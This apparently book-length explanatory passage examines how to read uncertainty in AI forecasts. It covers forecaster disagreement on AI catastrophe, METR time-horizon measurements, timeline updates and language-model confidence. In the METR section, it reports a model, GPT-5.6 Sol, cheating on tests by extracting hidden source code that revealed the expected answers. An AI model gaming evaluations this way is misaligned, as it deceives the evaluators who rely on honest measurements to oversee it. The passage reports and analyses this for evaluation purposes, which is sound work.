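| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap, because it would alarm Yael much more than Blake, while a no would narrow it. Rosenberg and colleagues average the two outcomes by combining the pair's chances of a yes into a single 22%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% less than now. But the 5.35% is a share of a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the gap after a yes (30.3 points) by 22% and the gap after a no (19.2 points) by 78% gives 21.7 points, an expected fall of 1.0 point, or 4.6%.

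Even that expected narrowing depends on using the combined 22% chance of a yes. Yael puts the chance of a yes at 31.5%, and by the martingale property, her two possible estimates, weighted by that chance, average to the 22.9% she started with. Blake's estimate hardly changes, so Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Someone who used Blake's 15% chance of a yes would expect the gap to fall to 20.9 points. The expected convergence comes almost entirely from Blake's belief that Yael overestimates the chance of a yes.

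### How informative the best questions were

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each participant would learn from the answer to each question. They report that for at least half of each group, some question was at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. They illustrate this with two questions that would be about as informative as the median participant's best one. The first five rows of this table give their figures and the typical change each implies.

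| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 20% |
| If the answer is yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If the answer is no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Typical change | 9.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Share of uncertainty removed, by entropy | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| Share of uncertainty removed, by variance | 4.7% | 1.4% |

Both sets of figures satisfy the martingale property, since 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% is 25%, and the sceptic's figures average 1%.

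Rosenberg and colleagues' "5 to 10%" is a share of entropy, which is the most a person could learn from any question. They put this maximum at about 0.24 for someone whose credence is 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. They use base-10 logarithms instead of base 2, but this doesn't affect the 5 to 10% figure.

The sceptic's question scores nearly twice as high as the concerned participant's when measured by entropy, but less than a third as high when measured by variance, because the sceptic's changes are large in proportion but small in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. That choice is reasonable for someone deciding how seriously to take a small risk, but it is less useful for judging whether the two sides would come close to agreeing, which depends on how far each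 would move towards the other.

One could write these forecasts as "25%, range 6 to 30%" and "1%, range 0.4 to 3.4%". The ranges don't overlap. Each person can expect to learn something from her best question without expecting the answer to bring her close to the other side's view.

These figures may also be too favourable, because they describe each participant's own best question out of more than 30. Some of the ten-minute forecasts will have made a question look more informative than it was, and choosing the highest score tends to select those errors. No single question due to be answered by 2030 did as well across a whole group. The best removed 2.4% of the median concerned participant's entropy and 1.2% of the median sceptic's.

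### Why they still disagreed

The best short-term questions removed about a twentieth of the gap between the groups. They should have removed much more if the groups had disagreed mainly about the next few years. But 2030 is early in a period that runs to 2100, and the participants considered the questions one at a time, so nobody knows how far their forecasts would move if several surprising answers arrived together. The sceptics also started so low that they could not expect to move much. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can coherently assign at most a 10% chance to later raising it above 1%.

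A large part of the dispute between the two groups is about how soon the danger would come, and much of the evidence that would separate them may come later. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups also estimated the chance of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group put it at 35% before 2100 and 40% over the next thousand years, and the sceptics put it at 7.6% and 30%.

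New evidence also helps less when people disagree about what it would mean. Ten of the participants said they would worry more about catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said they would worry less, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. Working out what such growth would imply might settle that disagreement, but watching the growth figures wouldn't.

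Misunderstanding the other side, or thinking too little, explains less of the disagreement than critics of the first tournament supposed. In a survey at the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without having thought through its consequences.

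Some of their opinions also seem not to have been fully thought through. The participants twice considered a scenario in which AI kills people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in this scenario was 37%. When they returned to the question for about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such event. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Forecasts that change this much between ten minutes and an hour contain a good deal of uncertainty that more thought could resolve, even if the headline estimates hardly moved.

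The groups also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. Many sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often go extinct, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. One concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure".

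Two people can reach very different probabilities of extinction by breaking the question into different steps. Suppose one thinks extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. She gets a 6% chance of extinction. The other thinks survival requires four things to go right, with the same 50% chance at each step, and gets 94%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and each can follow the other's argument. They need to discuss which list describes the situation better, and whether one thing going right in the first list would really prevent extinction, or one thing going wrong in the second would really cause it.

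This explanation fits the results better than a lack of discussion does, because it explains how people could understand each other's arguments and still give them very different weight. The difference may still be open to argument. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, for example, and one could check how well such arguments have predicted events in other fields. Most participants had already chosen one of the two starting points, but an onlooker who finds both reasonable and can't rank them is in the same position as Ingrid with her two tests for pain in crabs.

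Social influence is harder to assess. For each group, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named AI safety researchers said that their estimates of the probability of catastrophe had halved, although the median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer to that question.

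People might follow their peers to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants more likely treated a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that important evidence had appeared. One sceptic said there was little reason to follow the safety researchers if they changed their views, since their current reasoning was unconvincing. The study can't separate these motives because it didn't vary who the participants heard from or whether their peers would see their answers.

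The students in Basel gained more from a stranger's estimate than from their own second thoughts, so one might expect each group to give the other's view some weight. But it isn't obvious which kind of average suits such different probabilities. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues use to combine a pair's chances of a yes, gives 1.7%.

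### What a failure to agree can show

The eight weeks of thinking had some effect. Leaving aside one sceptic who corrected a typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates. Five sceptics moved up and four moved down, so their changes mostly cancelled out in the median. Two people can also both improve their reasoning and stay just as far apart, if each corrects mistakes unrelated to the other's position. An estimate can also become more resilient without changing, as with the specialist who was still at 10% after a long interview.

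The participants had also done much of their thinking before the project began. The sceptics had spent months on similar questions in the tournament, and many of the concerned group worked on AI risk. The project therefore tested the effect of eight more weeks of discussion, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first eight weeks someone spends on the subject. No comparison group spent the same two months without the discussions, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have moved from the news alone. The outcome is also unknown, so nobody can tell which changes brought people closer to the truth.

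The choice of participants limits how far the results apply to other people. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, aiming for those with estimates below 1% or above 10%. People in between, who may find more merit in both cases, might have changed their estimates more. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Each side had 11 people, so its median is one person's estimate, and a single participant could account for a change from 0.10% to 0.12%. With so few forecasters, Rosenberg and colleagues also could not reliably rank many of the crux questions above others.

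Another weakness of the cruxes is that they rest on what people said they would think in future. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. But during the two-month project, a few of them lowered their estimates substantially, one from 60% to 30%, because policymakers had begun to pay attention to the risk.

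## How to read ranges in estimates about AI

METR tests AI models to measure the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, and a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

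In June 2026, METR (2026) tested an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
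| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. They estimate a quantity, not a probability, but a reader can still ask what would narrow them.

More tasks would narrow the interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR calculates its intervals by drawing random samples from the tasks and attempts it already has, repeating the analysis on each sample, and measuring how much the results vary. The interval therefore mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the test. As a rule of thumb, using four times as many tasks of the same kinds would halve the interval's width on a logarithmic scale, to about 7.5 to 21 hours.

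Adding more tasks would not show which of the three scoring rules to use, because the choice depends on what someone wants the horizon to measure. A company that needs work done within the rules should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model can achieve by any means might count it as success. Neither rule suits someone who wants to know whether the model could have done the task honestly, because a cheating attempt doesn't show that.

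Leaving out those attempts seems fairer, but METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Once someone has chosen to measure what the model can do without exploiting loopholes, new evidence would help narrow the interval. METR could close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

METR did not need to settle on a number to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other test results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

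The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a different problem. METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the roughly 230 tasks it had then, none of which was longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long, and repeating the same tasks won't help. Longer tasks would, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

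METR published new measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

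The models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Testing models on longer tasks can therefore reduce the uncertainty about work that a computer can mark, but it leaves open how similar that work is to the rest of a researcher's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because they describe different kinds of work.

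### What METR's intervals leave out

METR's intervals allow for the choice of tasks but not for the choice of analysis. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried several alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model it had measured by March 2026. The standard analysis assumes that a model's chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

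where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Pretend it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
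| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, better results give a shorter horizon because they change the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the formula can only fit those failures with a curve that falls slowly and so takes longer to reach 50%. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply, and it crosses 50% at 9 hours.

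METR could discover this without running another test, so more thought could resolve this part of the uncertainty. In the same month, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, again with no new data. METR also estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Reducing that error, by contrast, would require timing more people, and the adjustment in the table is only a rough guess at its effect.

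Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the horizon but kept it inside the original interval. METR's human task times come from people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, also accounts for those who failed, which lengthens the estimated task times and raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

The same reanalysis found the doubling time much more secure than the horizons themselves, because it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Suppose three models released four months apart have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, but every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3. The true horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double every four months. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people.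 ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data from METR.

If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months of progress. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to about 18 months, so a forecaster who relied on that one model would get very different dates depending on how METR scored cheating.

### When AI will reach a milestone

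The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's horizons to predict when AI will reach a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. At that point, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

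Two large changes contributed to this. Kokotajlo now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

A simple calculation, which is not the group's own model, shows how the two changes combine. Suppose that the horizon is 12 hours today, that it doubles at a constant rate, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. The wait is then

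doubling time × log₂(hours required / 12)

| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 49.3 months | 35.9 months |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 40.6 months | 29.5 months |

Together the changes shorten the wait by 19.8 months. The lower requirement accounts for 8.7 of those months if the forecaster applies it before changing the doubling time, but only 6.3 if she applies it afterward. How much of the revision came from each change therefore depends on the order in which she makes them.

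Kokotajlo's requirement is for the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Opus 4.6, that was only a little over an hour. Starting from there would make both waits longer, but the lower requirement would still save 6.3 or 8.7 months, because dividing the target by three always saves 1.58 doublings.

The faster doubling time came partly from new models' results and partly from what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "further analysis" of results they already had. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That was new evidence, but he had to judge what it implied, and measuring more horizons would not tell him whether he was right. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They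 added other methods, including one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. Their dates hardly changed, but they felt somewhat more confident in them, meaning they thought their forecasts had become more resilient.

Less than three months later, they revised them sharply. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

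All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the new date is not directly comparable with April's. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A large revision after such a surprise can be coherent, and it does not prove that the group was overconfident in August, since events with a 4% chance do happen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that people who were paying attention should have revised their estimates earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing faster progress for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

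The November update uses several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. This spread may make the forecast look more secure than it is, because some of the methods use the same estimate of the speed-up, from METR. If that estimate is too high, their dates will all be too early.

### Broad timelines

Earlier in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at almost all mental work, but his median was 2030 and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's 80% interval for AI that transforms the world ran from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. Someone who hears only "2030" or "2038" will probably imagine a range of a few years either side.

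Kokotajlo had a definite credence for each period, such as 28% for the current US presidential term, so a broad interval like his is not an indeterminate credence. Its width also doesn't show how easily evidence could change the forecast. By November, he and his co-authors gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

A narrow spread among forecasters can also look like certainty about the date. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036, but each answer is only the median of one person's distribution. A month earlier, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The milestones differ, but not by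 enough to explain why one range spans 5 years and the other 168.

Ord doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved until transformative AI is nearly here, when only hurried measures will be possible. He therefore wants people to prepare for both early and late arrival. For example, a book might take five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first and makes the book useless, the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. An author who plans around the most alarming date would abandon it too soon.

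One researcher agreed that timelines should be broad but still thought most people in the field should focus on short ones, reasoning that work aimed at an early arrival rarely does much harm if AI arrives late. Another reader was sceptical, because AI companies have used the belief that powerful AI is close to justify pushing ahead with it themselves. Ord also accepts that safety work may be especially valuable now, while few people are doing it.

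These people could agree on the probability of every date and still disagree about what to do, so a better forecast wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They would need to compare how much good each kind of work does if AI comes early and if it comes late.

### The probability of catastrophe

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be between 10 and 25%, including both failures of the AI itself and its misuse by people and governments. This clarifies which outcomes the range covers, but not whether he expected evidence or further thought to shift his estimate within it. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90%, which rules out little more than near-certainty in either direction.

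Some ranges come from a vague question. One AI safety researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at 35%. He mostly agrees with a colleague who thinks a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover. If someone asked this researcher for the probability of "doom", both 9% and 35% would be honest answers. The questioner could remove the ambiguity by saying which event she meant.

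A range can also depend on what people decide to do. Suppose a minister's adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if governments slow AI development and 40% if they don't, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is 25%. News of a treaty to slow development would move her to 10%, so for her, more evidence could resolve the uncertainty between the two numbers. The minister may have some control over which number applies, and so should not treat the 25% as fixed.

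Another researcher who publishes forecasts of AI progress says that these probabilities usually lean towards the researcher's own view before deferring to anyone else. If everyone adjusted their published numbers towards everyone else's, the same opinions would circulate and look like independent agreement. This researcher's timelines become somewhat wider, with a later median, after taking other people's views into account. Readers need to know whether forecasters are reporting their own reasoning or the probabilities they would bet on.

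The spread of answers in a survey is a different kind of range. The same 59 people at the 2026 summit estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Middle half of the answers | 14 to 50% |
| Lowest and highest | 5% and 95% |

A spread of different people's estimates does not show how unsure each person is, so reporting this one as "AI safety leaders think the risk is 14 to 50%" would be a mistake.

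Some of the spread arises because respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. The result also depends on who answered. The organisers invited people who already worked on existential risk, and one critic said the guests came from a cluster that represents perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. More responses from the same kind of people would make the median more precise but not more representative.

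### Why the average matters

Suppose a researcher thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard to control, with a 50% risk. She should put the probability of catastrophe at 25.5%, the ordinary average of the two risks.

The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* instead summarised this sort of uncertainty with a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For 1% and 50%, that is 7.1%. Someone who used 7.1% as her credence would be willing to sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, even though the ticket is worth $25.50 on her own assumptions.

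Forecasters can reasonably use a geometric average to combine several people's opinions. Unlike those opinions, the researcher's 1% and 50% correspond to alternative states of the world, each with its own chance of being the true one, so the rules of probability require the ordinary average.

Learning how hard AI is to control would move her estimate up or down by 24.5 points, which a reader can't tell from the average alone. That possible shift is a reason to study the question, but it does not lower the risk she faces before she has the answer.

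A related mistake can make an estimate too low when catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. Suppose it requires two steps, each of which might have a probability of 10% or 90%. A forecaster who averages each step's probability to 50% and then multiplies gets 25%. But perhaps a single unknown, such as how quickly AI improves, makes both steps likely or both unlikely. The risk is then either 1% or 81%, which average to 41%. The forecaster can find this error by thinking about how the steps are connected.

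### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from established physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no set of similar past events and no accepted theory, so they must rely on judgment. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show that their judgment is useful here, because nobody can check whether a person who said 1% should have said 0.01%.

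In the adversarial collaboration, two well-informed groups still had medians of 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of discussion. Even forecasts over a few months have gone wrong. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic and that a prominent researcher had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

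But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend on safety, and whatever amount it chooses makes sense only for some levels of risk. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, and ministers consider its cost as bad as a 0.005% chance of catastrophe. The safeguard is worth having if the risk is above 0.05%. The typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant in the collaboration would both support it, despite their very different estimates.

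If the safeguard costs a hundred times as much, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%. The two groups would now disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies fully, since no track record shows which group to believe. A minister who compromised on 10% would be using a number that neither group accepts. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of possible risks, so they would treat the disagreement much like a very wide range.

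Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. By the start of 2028, it should be reasonably clear whether the AI Futures Project was right about a superhuman AI researcher. If it was right, that would be a reason to trust its next forecast of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would be dangerous, which many of the sceptics and the concerned group disagree about.

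### Questions to ask about a published range

METR's study of Anthropic produced three ranges that might seem to describe the same number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also said the company's true rate of improvement could be from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). A reader could ask the following questions about these or any other ranges in estimates about AI.

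- **What is it a range of?** METR's figures are for a quantity, the speed of improvement on well-defined tasks. They are not probabilities, and METR warns that tasks that are easy to check may exaggerate the real improvement.
- **Does it describe one opinion or several?** The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's overall judgment. The "35 to 65%" in the AI Futures Project's forecast could be read as a range that all the authors share or as the lowest and highest of their separate estimates.
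- **Which uncertainty does it include?** The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from a statistical calculation under one set of assumptions. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows what happens when the assumptions change. A reader who saw only the first would think a figure of 1.2 had almost been ruled out.
- **What does it take for granted?** METR compared recent progress with an earlier period that may have been unusually slow. If it was, "twice as fast" partly reflects a low starting point. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody substantially slows development.
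- **What would narrow it, and by when?** Test scores for Anthropic's next few models would show whether the faster pace has lasted. Some of the relevant evidence already exists, but Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful from the public report. Publishing it could narrow an outsider's range without METR learning anything.
- **Would a different number within the range change what anyone should do?** If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, a total of 1.3 means that AI has made progress about 1.24 times as fast, and a total of 3 means 2.6 times. The lower figure would remove the main reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision, while the higher one would make its forecast look cautious. Someone whose plans fail if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 should therefore try to find out which is closer, and should not wait for the answer before making a second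 plan.

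## How to read uncertainty stated by AI models

Someone who asks a language model whether a ceasefire will last until spring may get the reply "60 to 80%". A language model writes text one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, partly at random. The user often can't tell whether the model wrote the range this way, like any other text, or the company running the model asked it the question many times and reported the spread of the answers.

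### Where the numbers come from

A figure of 70% for "yes" can arise in at least four ways.

| How the 70% arises | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The model gives the token "yes" a probability of 70% | How likely the model is to write "yes" next, after this exact wording |
| The model answers "yes" in 14 of 20 attempts | How stable its answer is when the random choices change |
| The model writes "70%" | Which number its training makes likely in this context |
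| Seven of ten different models answer "yes" | How far the models agree |

Token probabilities depend on phrasing, because a model divides the probability of one answer among wordings such as "yes", "correct" and "it will". Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that companies generally don't release token probabilities for their leading reasoning models, and that training on human feedback makes these probabilities less well calibrated. Researchers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers.

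How much repeated answers vary depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, however little information it has. Rewording the question can reveal variation that repetition misses. A model might always answer "yes" to both "Will the ceasefire hold until March?" and "Will the ceasefire collapse before March?". *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) therefore measures variation between paraphrases separately from variation among answers to one wording.

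Agreement among different models is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies train them on much of the same text. For example, ten models may all give the same name for the current minister, even though that person resigned last month.

None of these figures shows what would narrow the uncertainty. A model may be split 70 to 30 because it hasn't finished a calculation, because the event happened after its training ended, or because the question has two meanings. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) similarly divides uncertainty into ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in choosing tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) proposes inferring the source from the pattern of repeated answers. That could work when the answers fall into groups that match different readings of the question. But if the answers are evenly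 split between two release dates for a film, the question may not specify the country, or the model may be mixing up the dates.

The model's internal calculations may contain more information than its answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Ahdritz and colleagues, who trained small programs to read those calculations. The programs could distinguish questions nobody could answer from questions a larger model could answer. A user who sees only the reply can't read the calculations, but she can run an experiment.

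### Testing with more thought, then with more evidence

She asks the question 20 times with brief reasoning and no documents, 20 times with longer reasoning and no documents, and 20 times with brief reasoning and web search results. The second and third sets each differ from the first in only one way, so she can see whether longer reasoning or the search results affected the answers.

Suppose she tries this on two questions. The first is whether 4,187 × 2,963 is more than 12.4 million. The product is 12,406,081, so the answer is yes. The second is whether a town council approved a new bridge last week, after the model's training ended. The answer is no. The figures below are invented. The squared error is the square of the gap between the share of "yes" answers and the truth, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Its average over many questions is called the Brier score.

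| | Product: "yes" | Squared error | Bridge: "yes" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning, no documents | 12 of 20 | 0.16 | 12 of 20 | 0.36 |
| Longer reasoning, no documents | 20 of 20 | 0 | 18 of 20 | 0.81 |
| Brief reasoning, with search results | 13 of 20 | 0.12 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The two questions look identical in the first row. More thought resolves the uncertainty about the product, and evidence from a search resolves the uncertainty about the vote.

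Longer reasoning also made the answers about the bridge more uniform, but it moved them in the wrong direction. Perhaps the model repeated the argument that councils usually approve such plans until approval sounded certain. A user who looked only at the spread would conclude that thinking had helped. She also needs to check accuracy, which she can do by running the same test on similar questions whose answers she already has.

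With 20 answers in each condition, a difference of three or four could easily be chance, so the move from 12 to 13 in the last row isn't evidence that search helped with the arithmetic. If neither more thought nor search changes the answers, she should try clarifying the question, since the council may have approved the money for the bridge but not its route.

A calculator would blur the distinction between more evidence and more thought, because the model would receive the calculator's output as new text even though the answer already followed from the question. Nadia had a similar choice when she could either work out her digit or ask a colleague who had already done so.

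### What happens when models think for longer

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, ran an experiment close to this one. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many of their statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels and asked models to guess them. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

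| Condition | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 41.7% |
| Best reasoning allowance (64 to 192 tokens) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens, the maximum | 41.7% |
| With web search | 88.3% |

The rise from 41.7% to 45.0% amounts to only ten statements and may be chance. The fall to 35.7% amounts to 28 statements and is harder to dismiss as chance. The model's guesses also became more overconfident, exceeding the scientists' confidence by an average of 6% with no reasoning and 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning.

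Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC published the statements online with their labels, so the search may have found the labels themselves. If so, the result would still show that the model lacked information, but not that it could judge a statement from the underlying science. Also, the experiment measures agreement with the scientists' confidence, not how often the statements are true.

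Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions without outside sources. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and to write "I don't know" otherwise. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points when it went from about 300 tokens to 3,300.

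Most of the extra errors came from answering more questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined with less reasoning. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with invented supporting details, and 2005 was wrong. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it reasoned for longer, but 93% of the improvement on SimpleQA came from writing "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer.

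Zhao and colleagues explain this with questions about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can derive from anything else. Thinking longer can't give a model information about the birthday that isn't already in the model or the question. This limits how much thinking can help, but a model may start well below that limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points of accuracy on SimpleQA when their token allowance rose from 256 to 1,024, because the smaller allowance had often cut their reasoning short.

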